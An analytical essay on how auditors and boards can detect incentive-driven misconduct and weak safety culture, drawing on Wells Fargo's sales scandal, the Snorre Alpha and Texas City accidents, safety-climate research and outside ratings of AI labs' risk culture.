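In December 2013, internal auditors reviewed the team that looked into allegations of improper sales. They rated it "Effective" because the bank was identifying violations, investigating them and dismissing the people responsible. An investigation of simulated funding in Los Angeles also reassured them, because the bank's own monitoring had led to it. The auditors did not review individual allegations or ask bankers why they had broken the rules.

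The rating may have been fair if it covered only how the bank responded to reported cases. A bank can respond to every reported case on time while the number of cases keeps rising. The auditors told investigators that finding root causes was the job of the business, which knew its own staff and risks better. But the business had set the targets, so it was poorly placed to conclude that the targets were the cause.

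A 2012 audit of pay came closer to the problem. The auditors noted that the bonus plans depended largely on sales, but concluded that measures of customer service and sales quality balanced this enough. They relied mainly on plan documents and did not interview bankers about how the plans affected them.

For several years the auditors checked the work of a Community Bank team that inspected every branch every year, rather than visiting branches themselves. They rated the team "Effective" in 2010 and 2012. In 2014 they found that the team still had not fixed problems from 2012, so they stopped relying on it and began their own branch reviews.

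Wells Fargo's auditors rated the Community Bank's culture "Strong" for 2013 and 2014. Their evidence included the standing of the risk function, the results of other audits and what they had seen at committee meetings. They told investigators that culture was "squishy" and hard to test. In March 2016, ten months after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank over its sales practices, they still rated the Community Bank's culture "Satisfactory", partly because improvements were under way.

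### The signs in the bank's own records

The bank's investigators had identified the likely cause in August 2004, when they reported that staff felt unable to meet their targets without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they fell short. Two other banks had dismissed far fewer people for such cheating after changing their sales incentives, and the investigators recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or dropping its targets. They sent the report to the chief auditor at the time, among others. Wells Fargo's directors found no evidence that anyone took it further.

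Later records pointed the same way:

| Indicator | What the records showed | A more innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations of sales misconduct | 288 in the second quarter of 2007 and 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013; the rate per employee nearly tripled | Staff became more willing to report, or monitoring improved |
| Dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct | 61 and 447 in the same two quarters; the rate per employee quadrupled | The bank became stricter |
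| Share of new accounts into which customers put money | About 90% in 2005; below 80% in 2012 | More customers changed their minds |
| Hotline reports | By August 2013, the Community Bank had more per 1,000 staff than any other part of the company | Its staff trusted the hotline more |
| Complaints | In July 2012, the head of investigations noted an increase in complaint letters to executives | Customers became more demanding |
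| Staff turnover | At least 30% a year from 2011 to 2015, with a peak of 41% | Retail jobs often have high turnover |

Any one of these explanations could be true, but they are less convincing together. Better monitoring would produce more allegations and dismissals, but it would not stop customers from putting money into their new accounts. Sales pressure would explain all six signs. The turnover figures are the weakest evidence because turnover was also high at other financial companies, where 28% of tellers left in 2010, compared with 33% at the Community Bank. Allegations and dismissals should also not count as separate signs, since most dismissals began with an allegation.

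Consultants put some of these trends together only after the scandal, but the auditors had received many of the underlying figures. In July 2012, the head of investigations wrote to senior auditors about a "spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". They did not follow up, and one of them said he had assumed the investigators were dealing with it. Auditors later said the numbers had not seemed alarming.

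The bank's preferred measure of success, the average number of products per household, would not have helped auditors find the bad accounts. It stood at 6.16 at the end of 2013 and fell only to 6.14 when the consultants excluded accounts that customers had never funded. Because the average covered millions of households, even a very large number of bad accounts could barely change it.

### Why 1% dismissed did not mean 99% honest

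In November 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, asked how many people the bank was dismissing for sales misconduct. The answer was about 1,000 a year, or 1% of the Community Bank's workforce. Stumpf, Tolstedt and other leaders were pleased, because they took this to mean the other 99% were behaving well. Stumpf repeated the figure in a May 2015 email and denied that the problem was systemic.

The bank dismissed only the people it caught. If it caught one wrongdoer in five each year, 5% of staff were breaking the rules, but if it caught one in 20, the figure was 20%. The number of dismissals is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which is closer to the truth.

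An auditor could estimate the detection rate by taking a random sample of new accounts and asking customers whether they had requested them. Suppose customers had not authorized 40 accounts in a sample of 2,000, and the bank's investigators already knew about four of those. The bank would be detecting roughly one unauthorized account in ten. The auditor would need a source for customers' contact details other than the new account's file, since the banker might have falsified them.

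The 1% was also an annual figure. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016. With about 100,000 jobs and turnover of 35% a year, the Community Bank would have employed some 275,000 people over five years. Dismissing 1,000 a year would amount to 1.8% of them, not counting those whose misconduct the bank never caught.

A fall in dismissals can be misleading too. The bank paused its proactive monitoring for sales misconduct from late 2013 into early 2014, while it looked for causes. American Banker reports that executives also took steps that reduced the number of employees caught. When dismissals fell from 1,327 in 2014 to 960 in 2015, a director could not tell from those numbers alone whether staff were behaving better or the bank was checking less. Behavior probably did improve somewhat, because the number of accounts with suspected simulated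 funding also fell.

Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's former risk chief, still defends its record. She told American Banker that 5,300 dismissals came to less than one person per branch per year, and that other banks would struggle to do better. That figure includes only the people who were caught. She may be right that other banks had similar problems, but that would not show that Wells Fargo's problem was small.

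### The case against two auditors

In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, brought charges against David Julian, Wells Fargo's former chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, who had been in charge of auditing the Community Bank. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) followed a 38-day hearing.

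The OCC found that both men had known about the misconduct since 2013 and had recklessly failed to plan audits that would detect it. From 2014 through 2016, a management committee on which Julian sat almost always ranked sales practices among the bank's five highest risks. In those three years the auditors planned only one audit that would have directly tested sales practices in the branches, a review of account opening, and in October 2015 they removed sales practices from its scope. Julian nevertheless told the board's audit committee several times, most recently in February 2016, that the audit would focus on account opening and sales practices.

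The finding is hard to reconcile with the directors' statement that the auditors began their own branch reviews after 2014, though those reviews may have covered other subjects. Julian's words support the OCC. In September 2016, after the bank announced settlements over the scandal, he wrote that he would like to say his team had tested for such activity in the Community Bank, but "I don't think we did."

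McLinko acknowledged at the hearing that the auditors could have checked how managers adjusted targets when a branch was short-staffed, and whether customers had agreed to transfers of their money. He had never asked his team to test whether the sales targets were reasonable. The OCC found that he had not been sufficiently independent of the Community Bank, and that Julian had given the board false comfort. In May 2015 Julian told directors that audits of sales practices had found nothing systemic.

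Both men contested the findings. Julian argued that it made sense to monitor the business rather than test its controls while those controls were changing, and that directors had already heard about the problem from others. He had raised it himself at a management risk committee in October 2013. An expert witness for McLinko testified that McLinko's audit planning met professional standards. The OCC replied that monitoring could not show whether controls worked, and that by Julian's reasoning auditors might never test a process that kept changing. The OCC's reply seems right even for a pause in testing of a few months, and more so for a pause of three years.

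In January 2025 the OCC ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. Both appealed, and in April the OCC (2025) announced that Julian would pay $100,000 and McLinko $50,000 under settlements that included personal cease-and-desist orders against unsafe practices. According to American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, the OCC first sought $2 million from Julian and raised its demand after he refused to settle. Later in 2025 the OCC settled its last case, against Russ Anderson, without requiring any payment. It had previously ordered her to pay $10 million.

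The judge who had heard the cases for the OCC speculated that the agency no longer expected the appeals courts to support it. Because of the settlements, no appeals court decided whether the two auditors had been reckless, so the case is a weak guide to when auditors are legally liable. The evidence about what the auditors tested is stronger, since much of it comes from their own plans and testimony. An audit head could apply it by checking whether each of the organization's highest-ranked risks has an audit that tests it where it arises.

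### How to carry out an incentive analysis

The IIA now requires auditors to assess whether incentives fit an organization's objectives. The 2012 pay audit at Wells Fargo made a similar assessment but reached the wrong conclusion because it examined only documents. Auditors can do better by predicting how people will respond to an incentive and then checking whether they do.

An auditor can start by listing everything that a person in a particular job can gain or lose, including pay, ratings, promotion, public rankings and the manager's attention, and then look closely at minimum requirements. Wells Fargo's bonus plans rewarded good customer service, but branch bankers had to reach minimum sales before they qualified for any bonus, so better service earned no bonus for a banker below the minimum. The auditor can then compare the written rules with what happened. Witnesses said that promotions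 at Wells Fargo regularly went to the best sellers, regardless of what was written in the plans about balance.

Next, work out what a fairly honest person would do when the target is out of reach. Imagine a banker late in the afternoon who needs two more accounts and has no customers waiting. The easiest ways to get them are the ones to look for, and most of them leave a trace:

| Shortcut | Trace to look for |
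|---|---|
| Selling a customer accounts they do not need | Several accounts opened on the same day and never used |
| Opening accounts for relatives | Customers who share an address or surname with the banker |
| Moving money to make an account look used | A deposit of exactly the required minimum, withdrawn soon afterward |
| Holding back sales for a campaign | Few new accounts in late December and many in early January |
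| Keeping customers away from surveys | One phone number or email address that appears in many customers' files |

The auditor should write these predictions down before looking at the data, along with the results that would count against them. If pressure is the cause, the traces should be most common where pressure is greatest, such as at the end of a quarter or in branches just short of their targets, and rare among staff who have no targets. In every year from 2008, Wells Fargo customers funded a smaller share of new accounts in January than in the average month. That fits the prediction, but it does not prove that staff opened the accounts without permission, because a customer who gives in to a persistent banker may also leave an account empty. The auditor would have to ask customers whether they had agreed to the accounts.

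The last step is to interview people who missed their targets. Their names should come from performance records, because a manager might suggest only the contented ones. An auditor can ask what happened in the following weeks, who called them, and how colleagues in the same branch met the target. The interviews should include some people who have left. Successful sellers are worth interviewing too, but they have more to lose by being frank.

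An auditor can then use the records to settle some disagreements between staff and managers. The OCC alleged that Russ Anderson had told its examiners that nobody lost their job for missing sales targets. An auditor could check what share of the employees who missed their targets in one quarter were still employed a year later, and compare it with the share for those who met them. A large gap would justify reading the personnel files, but it would not prove that managers had dismissed people for low sales, since weak sellers may also leave by choice.

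Misconduct at Wells Fargo rose as the sales targets became harder to meet and fell after the bank began to ease them. But the bank was also paying more attention to sales practices by then, so even a thorough analysis of the data cannot show how much of the improvement came from lower targets. In 2016 Tolstedt agreed to a pilot that would remove second checking accounts from the bonus plans, but the bank abolished all its sales targets before the pilot began. If the bank had run the pilot earlier in randomly chosen branches, it could have compared them with the rest to separate the effect of easing targets from that of closer attention.

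### When an indicator becomes a target

Many of the records in an incentive analysis are unobtrusive indicators, or signs of behavior that people leave during ordinary work. They are collected without questioning staff, so they don't depend on staff being frank, but they keep this advantage only while people have no reason to change the signs they leave. Raaijmakers suggests that supervisors use machine learning to look for patterns in such material, including accounting records, audit systems and the digital traces of employees' daily routines.

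Wells Fargo's incentive rules gave staff a reason to make sure new accounts were funded. In the early 2000s, the bank began tracking the share of new accounts that customers funded, as a check on the quality of sales. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if this rate fell below 85%. By the end of 2013, the rate was also part of ordinary bankers' bonus plans. Under one version of the rules, bankers got credit for a new account only after it received a $100 deposit.

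If customers fund 78 of a branch's 100 new accounts and bankers secretly move customers' money into ten of the others, the funding rate rises from 78% to 88%. The indicator therefore looks better the more staff misuse customers' money. Some dismissed employees said they had done this because of the quality thresholds.

A threshold can also lower the standard for people who would otherwise exceed it. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to keep the share of funded accounts above the 87.5% guideline. She also warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded, because she thought a branch with a perfect record was probably missing sales.

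The customer survey had the same problem. Employees entered false phone numbers, or their own email addresses, so that the bank could not reach customers who might give a poor score. In one case, a branch manager's scheme led to the deletion of at least 192 customers' phone numbers. Stumpf wrote in his May 2015 email that about two-thirds of the people dismissed had cheated the monitoring, for example by changing phone numbers, and he seemed to find this reassuring. It should have worried him, because good survey results were one of his reasons for trusting the sales model.

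A measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it, a tendency often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Organizations can keep some indicators out of bonus plans and rankings, but managers may then ignore them, as Wells Fargo's leaders ignored much of what their own investigators reported. Organizations can also pair each rewarded figure with a check that staff can't easily influence. After the scandal, the bank began to email customers automatically whenever someone opened an account in their name. That works only if the address belongs to the customer, so someone also has to verify a sample of addresses.

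Auditors can look for signs of gaming in the indicator. If many branches report a funding rate just above 87.5% and very few report one just below it, staff are probably manipulating the figure. A sudden improvement soon after a measure enters the bonus plan also needs checking. At Wells Fargo, the funding rate rose from below 80% in 2012 to above 95% by 2016, when bankers had their strongest incentive yet to inflate it. But accounts with suspected simulated funding became less common from late 2013 to July 2015, when the count ended, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

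## Two culture surveys taken before accidents

Two assessments in the oil industry are useful because the people who made them didn't know an accident was coming, whereas the people who investigated Commonwealth Bank and Wells Fargo already knew what had gone wrong. Staff on the Norwegian oil platform Snorre Alpha answered a safety culture survey in 2003, a year before a serious gas blowout. Workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, took part in the other assessment in late 2004, a few months before an explosion there killed 15 people. The Snorre Alpha results were reassuring, but the Texas City results were alarming.

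### A favorable survey at Snorre Alpha

In November 2004 Statoil, the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor, was preparing to reuse an old well on Snorre Alpha to save the cost of drilling a new one. According to the company history site Equinor Industriminne, workers were pulling tubing out of the well so they could drill a new branch from it. The rising tubing acted like a piston and sucked in gas. Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* adds that the gas escaped through a worn section of casing and came out at the seabed.

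None of the platform's roughly 200 workers was hurt in the blowout. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, credit the crew's imagination with preventing a disaster. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority called the blowout one of the most serious incidents on the Norwegian shelf, and TerraDaily (2005) reports that Statoil was fined about €10 million.

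NOPSEMA's *Human Factors* (2020), a paper from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, describes the survey taken a year before the blowout. Its results were positive, but investigators later listed some of the strengths it had identified as causes of the blowout.

| What the 2003 survey indicated | What people concluded after the blowout |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments were rigorous | Statoil's own inquiry found "inadequate planning and appreciation of the risk" |
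| Staff complied with the rules | The same inquiry found that people had not followed governing documents |
| Safety had priority | Wackers and Coeckelbergh blamed a culture of "business performance optimization" |

The safety researcher Stian Antonsen compared the survey with the reports of two investigations to see whether it had predictive value. He published the comparison as a journal article, *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (2009), and as a chapter in *Assessing safety culture*.

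### Why the survey could have missed it

One possible reason is that the survey asked about the platform in general, while the blowout came from one job. Suppose 200 people answered on a five-point scale, and ten of them later planned or carried out the work on this well. If those ten gave the worst score, 1, and everyone else averaged 4.2, the overall average would still be about 4.0.

People also judge by what they have seen before. NOPSEMA gives the example of a maintenance crew split evenly over whether its company's safety system is good. The newcomers, who have never worked with another system, like it, but the veterans, who have used better ones, do not. The score reflects the crew's experience more than the system, and a crew with no veterans would have rated the same system highly.

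Employees who think of themselves as careful may also forget the times they broke a rule to meet a production target. Some questions are also ambiguous. A worker who disagrees that "safety is just as important as production" may think safety matters more or that it matters less, and may be describing a personal view or the company's.

NOPSEMA concludes that a fixed list of questions mostly captures an organization's stated values and is unlikely to uncover the assumptions its staff take for granted. This fits the Snorre Alpha results well. An oil company tells its staff that it assesses risks rigorously, and staff who have heard this often may well agree.

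The investigators could be wrong too. They knew about the blowout and started from a job that had gone badly. Perhaps most work on the platform was well planned and this job was an exception, in which case the survey accurately described an average day. The culture may also have changed during the year between the survey and the blowout.

Two later events support the investigators' view. Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) summarizes a further causal analysis, in which the company itself found weaknesses in its organization, management, systems and work processes. Such weaknesses would affect more than one well. The environmental group Bellona (2010) reports that after a near-disaster on another platform, the regulator ordered Statoil to explain why it had not learned from Snorre Alpha.

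### What Telos reported at Texas City

Texas City was the third-largest oil refinery in the United States, and 23 workers had died there in 30 years. After a fatal accident in September 2004, the refinery's manager, Don Parus, ordered a study of safety attitudes because he wanted to know the "brutal facts," according to *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* in the trade magazine ISHN. The main source on the study is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

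In January 2005, the Telos Group, a consultancy, reported on its survey of 1,080 employees and its interviews with 112 people, including the refinery's leaders and 69 supervisors. In the survey, workers ranked "making money" as management's first priority and "people" as its last. Employees said that the refinery rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else, and that time pressure and understaffing were major causes of accidents. They also described inadequate training and equipment in poor condition, and many felt blamed when they got hurt.

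The consultants wrote of "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people who worked closest to the equipment. Workers thought their managers cared too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. According to the report, this was because an injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, while the results of neglected maintenance might not appear until someone else had the job.

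Senior contractors were among the most useful witnesses because they also worked elsewhere. They identified specific hazards that they said would not exist at other plants in the area. Their experience gave Telos an outside basis for comparison, which NOPSEMA's inexperienced maintenance workers lacked.

On March 23, 2005, operators restarting one of the refinery's units overfilled a tower. At 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Flammable liquid burst from a stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapor exploded at about 1:20 p.m. All 15 people who died were in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit. Another 180 people were injured.

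The CSB found that the unit had too few staff during the startup, that operators lacked training and that several instruments did not work. Staff had checked off critical steps in the startup procedure without completing them. Telos had warned of many of the conditions that contributed to the accident, including a "check the box" mentality and poor staffing, training and equipment, though it did not predict which unit would fail or how.

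This is impressive, but the CSB chose which of the consultants' findings to quote after it knew about the explosion. Some of the fear was also probably a reaction to the deaths of three people at the refinery in 2004.

### Two months to act

Parus and his team accepted the findings. In February they presented the findings to two senior BP executives and asked them to put $41 million back into the following year's budget. BP had asked its refineries to cut their budgets by 25% in 2005, and Parus had so far won back less than half of Texas City's share. According to a CBS broadcast summarized in ISHN's *BP's own experts knew of risks at Texas plant* (2006), he also told his superiors in London that most workers thought the plant was unsafe.

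On March 15, the refinery's own safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." Two days later, and six days before the explosion, Parus sent all supervisors a summary of the survey report. He accepted responsibility for the results, but also wrote that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had made more than $1 billion the year before. BP's refining executives had praised the site's response to the survey and raised its bonus scores.

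The local managers had the report for only two months, which was too little time to retrain a workforce or replace old equipment, so it would be unfair to say they ignored it. But some measures that might have saved lives were quick and fairly cheap. Managers could have refused to start a unit with broken instruments, moved the trailers, or sent away people who were not needed during the startup. The refinery also skipped the safety review that should have come before the startup.

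BP had also had earlier warnings. A 2002 study pointed to the risk of a major accident at the site. In March 2004 BP's internal auditors in London reviewed 35 safety audits from across the company and found widespread tolerance of rule-breaking, poor understanding of major hazards, and problems with leadership and accountability in 28 business units. The chief executive of refining responded by telling managers to concentrate on compliance with a set of safety rules, most of which covered personal risks such as working at heights. Rule-breaking was the cheapest of the auditors' findings to act on, and concentrating on it put most of the burden on workers.

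As at Commonwealth Bank, the people with the power to act had received the bad news and agreed with much of it. A board that orders a culture survey could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand how it will respond to a bad result. At a refinery, for example, the board could decide that if the survey finds widespread fear of a catastrophe, no unit will start up until an engineer from outside production has checked its instruments. Managers would then have to argue for an exception to the rule rather than for a budget.

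### Low injury rates at a dangerous refinery

BP's executives considered stepping in at Texas City but decided against it because the refinery's injury rate had improved. They had confused personal safety with process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls, cuts and vehicle collisions, which are common and usually hurt one person. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, which are rarer and can kill many people at once.

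| Measure | Texas City's record |
|---|---|
| Injury rate | Lowest in the refinery's history in 2004; about a third of the industry average |
| Accidental releases from equipment | 399 in 2002; 607 in 2004 |
| Process safety actions closed | 95% in 2002; 79% in 2004, against a target of 90% |
| Mechanical availability, or time not lost to maintenance | 79th of 82 US refineries in 2004 |

Only the first of these figures, the injury rate, was good. An injury rate consists mostly of small accidents, so a campaign for seat belts and handrails can improve it even if corroded pipes go unrepaired. The risk of an explosion doesn't affect the rate until one happens. The refinery's rate may not even have measured personal safety well, since its safety plan acknowledged that staff were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences."

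The figure for releases comes from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker. The Baker panel examined all five of BP's US refineries and concluded that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The government's workplace safety agency made a similar mistake. According to the CSB, it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for sites where a catastrophe was more likely.

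The process safety manager at BP's Texas City refinery said that the share of completed actions had fallen since 2003, when the company removed that figure from the bonus formula. Managers seem to have neglected the figure after that change, whereas Wells Fargo staff manipulated an indicator after it was added to the bonus plan. An organization that wants an accurate figure and prompt action may need to keep the figure out of bonuses but have someone senior ask about it every month.

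### Do better scores go with fewer injuries?

Two cases cannot show how often surveys are right. To study this, researchers have mostly compared safety climate survey scores with injuries, which are common enough to count, and reported the result as a correlation. A correlation of 0 means that scores and injuries are unrelated, and −1 means that a higher score always goes with proportionately fewer injuries.

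Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined 11 results from studies that surveyed groups of workers first and counted injuries afterward. The average correlation was −0.24, which means the scores predicted injuries only a little better than chance. If scores and injury rates both followed a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 workplaces with below-average scores would later have above-average injuries, compared with 42 of every 100 with above-average scores.

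The results varied widely, and the true correlation could be as strong as −0.65 in some settings and slightly positive in others. Workers' views of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more consistently, with a correlation of −0.30. The prediction weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods. A survey therefore goes out of date, and the Snorre Alpha results were already a year old when the blowout happened.

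*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found a stronger average correlation of −0.39 across six studies of groups, but it did not separate injuries that came after the survey from those that came before it. Injuries also affect scores, because workers who have just seen a colleague hurt are likely to think worse of their employer's safety practices. Beus and colleagues combined ten results that compared scores with earlier injuries and found a correlation of −0.29, at least as strong as the correlation between scores and later injuries.

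The gap between −0.24 and −0.29 is too small to show which effect is stronger, and an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite order. Either way, readers of a survey need to know what happened at the site in the months before it, because a good score may only reflect recent luck.

A survey's wording can make it look more accurate than it is. Many questionnaires ask workers how dangerous their job is. Roofers will say "very" even if their employer is excellent, and they also get hurt more often than clerks. In three small studies that measured perceived danger separately, it had a correlation of −0.47 with past injuries, much stronger than the average for climate as a whole. Such questions partly measure the job, so an auditor studying culture should leave them out or compare only people who do similar work.

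Beus and colleagues cite a US government report suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. Workers who are afraid to report injuries could therefore give their company a poor survey score while few injuries are recorded, and the survey would look wrong because the injury record was incomplete.

### Evidence from American nuclear plants

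Injuries measure personal safety, so even a strong correlation with them would be weak evidence about the risk of explosions. A study of the US nuclear industry comes closer to process safety. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a survey from the summer of 2010 that covered 63 sites, or 97% of the country's operating nuclear plants. The researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and received 2,876 usable responses. They compared each site's average survey score with 11 performance measures from the same year and the next.

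| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Concerns that staff and contractors took to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
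| Accidents to staff | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

"Not significant" means that chance could easily explain the result. Chance alone would make about one of the 22 correlations with the overall score significant, but 13 were, so the relationship seems real, although some of the measures overlap. Only three of the 11 measures had a significant correlation in both years, so nobody could have said beforehand with much confidence which problems a low score would predict.

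The staff accident rate was the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. At these plants, a survey designed around nuclear safety was more closely related to reactor operation than to injuries. This supports the Baker panel's view that the two kinds of safety need separate measures.

Nearly everyone in the study agreed with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns." The average for that group of questions was 6.54 out of 7, but the answers had little connection with performance. Questions about whether colleagues actually identified and reported problems were much better indicators, because people seem to describe their colleagues more accurately than themselves. Sites with low scores on those questions had more staff and contractors going to the regulator, with a correlation of −0.48 in the following year.

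Morrow and colleagues warn that one survey cannot establish cause. A badly run plant might have both unhappy staff and more shutdowns, in which case improving morale would not reduce the shutdowns. The researchers also could not say what score counts as healthy.

Another kind of assessment places an organization on a rung of a "ladder" of cultural maturity. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports that better ratings went with worse safety outcomes. Such a result could arise, for example, if organizations that present themselves well to assessors get high ratings regardless of how they operate.

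Other researchers have written surveys specifically about process safety. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) examined how scores on one such survey related to incidents over a year. In 2020, NOPSEMA still saw no compelling evidence that any perception survey predicts safety outcomes. That conclusion seems slightly too strong for frequent events, given the nuclear results, but fair for disasters.

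### Why nobody can test a survey against disasters

Suppose half of 100 refineries score badly on a survey, and those refineries have twice the risk of a disaster, at one in 500 a year instead of one in 1,000. The 100 refineries together would have a disaster about once every seven years. Researchers would need almost 70 disasters, or about 450 years of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

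The same test is easy with minor injuries. If refineries with bad scores had 20 a year and the others had 10, the group would have 1,500 injuries in the first year, and the difference would be obvious. This is why so much of the research is about falls and cuts, even though industries such as oil and nuclear power adopted surveys largely because they feared worse accidents.

The same arithmetic makes it easy to dismiss a warning. If a refinery with a bad score had a one in 500 risk of disaster each year, a manager who did nothing would get through the next year safely 499 times out of 500. Each quiet year would seem to show the survey was alarmist. Famous cases, such as Commonwealth Bank, make warnings look more predictive than they are, because people usually look for old warnings only after something has gone wrong.

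A partial solution is to test surveys against precursors, the smaller failures that come before a disaster and happen often enough to count. At Texas City, for example, the liquid in the same tower rose above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups in the five years before the explosion. Operators did not report this, but the refinery's computers recorded it. Researchers could have checked whether units where staff complained of production pressure also exceeded their limits more often.

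This works only if the precursor leads toward the disaster. An overfilled tower clearly does, since the explosion began with a worse overfill. The link is much less direct for chemical impurities in a nuclear plant or the number of complaints to a regulator. A survey that predicts those may be measuring how tidy or contented a plant is rather than how likely it is to have a meltdown.

### What surveys are good for

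A survey is a reasonable way to decide which units auditors should examine. If one unit's workers doubt their managers' commitment to safety much more than workers in similar jobs elsewhere, the research suggests that the unit is somewhat more likely to have accidents. That is enough reason to send an auditor, but the link is too weak to use survey results to judge the unit or set a manager's bonus.

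A bad survey result deserves more weight than a good one, because staff usually have more reasons to hide problems than to invent them. Exceptions include pay disputes and recent accidents, so an auditor should ask for details that someone can check. At Texas City, people named broken equipment, missing staff and skipped procedures, and an inspector could have confirmed all three within days.

A good survey result should not be used as a reason to cancel an inspection or shorten a review. The Snorre Alpha results, for example, would not have justified looking less closely at how the platform planned its well work. The same applies to banks and other organizations whose worst failures are rare, including those in APRA's surveys.

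Interviews help to explain the scores and may contradict them. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes an assessment of Norway's national railway infrastructure agency in which the questionnaires and interviews gave different results. The assessors concluded that questionnaires alone were not enough. The Telos study also used both methods, but one case cannot show whether the interviews are why it did better than the survey at Snorre Alpha.

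Surveys can also prompt discussion. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a department at a nuclear plant that used its survey results to start investigating its own problems. The US National Academies, in guidance for the offshore oil industry, suggest that it may not matter much whether an assessment measures culture, as long as it leads people to work on communication, leadership and trust. This is sensible advice for a manager who wants to improve a department, but a board that wants assurance needs more, because staff can discuss safety frankly and usefully while the level gauge is still broken.

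## What outsiders have learned about safety culture at AI labs

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have not had an inquiry like the one at Commonwealth Bank. Nobody has published an account of a lab's culture that draws on its emails, audit reports and staff surveys. Outsiders have had to work from what the labs publish, their answers to questionnaires, and what their employees say in public.

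### Scoring culture from a company's own text

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks describing how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. One of their 65 criteria is whether the company "has a strong risk culture."

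On their scale, a framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely does, and 25% if it gives limited information. A score of 50% requires "evidence of partial implementation with a structured approach," 75% requires substantial detail, and 90% or 100% requires close to exemplary treatment. Companies earn credit for promising to build a risk culture or for describing parts of one, such as training and safety drills. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for safety drills and for interviewing its engineers about early signs of risk.

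Elon Musk's company xAI scored 50%. The only passage the researchers quote to support this score is a line about surveying employees "for their views and projections of important future developments in AI." Employees answering such a survey would forecast what AI will be able to do, not say whether they feel able to report a problem or whether anyone is rushing them. The line also comes from a list of things xAI "may publish." On the researchers' own scale, 10% or 25% would be easier to defend.

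The generous score made little difference to xAI's total. Risk culture makes up a third of the culture category, which makes up 10% of governance, which makes up a quarter of the overall score. A company that went from 0% to 100% on risk culture would gain less than one percentage point overall.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not match what a company does. For example, xAI promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. A framework can also omit protections that a company has. OpenAI scored 25% for its speak-up culture because its framework does not promise to protect people from retaliation for reporting concerns. OpenAI prohibits retaliation in a separate policy, which the researchers did not count because they compared only frameworks. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the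 framework of G42, which came third overall.

The ratings are more useful as a guide to what the companies have promised. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal audit, so readers cannot tell from their frameworks whether anyone independent inside the company checks that the promises are kept.

### Grades and a questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more kinds of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public information on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sent each a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every subject. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each received an F.

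One of the four indicators behind those grades is reporting culture. The institute's benchmark for good practice includes few leaks, no credible cases of retaliation in the past two years, and an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear." The evidence sheet for this indicator cites no such survey for any of the nine companies, so the experts had to judge from lawsuits, dismissals, contract disputes and press reports.

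Reports of retaliation and leaks are hard to interpret. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination, after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, but the order of events does not establish why she was fired. The institute found no reports of retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, which could mean that their staff have no complaints or are afraid to voice them.

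A lab could meet the 70% benchmark and still have a serious problem, because a good average can hide fear within a small group, as it may have done at Snorre Alpha. If the only frightened people at a lab of 2,000 were the 40 who test models for dangerous abilities, 98% of staff would still agree with the statement.

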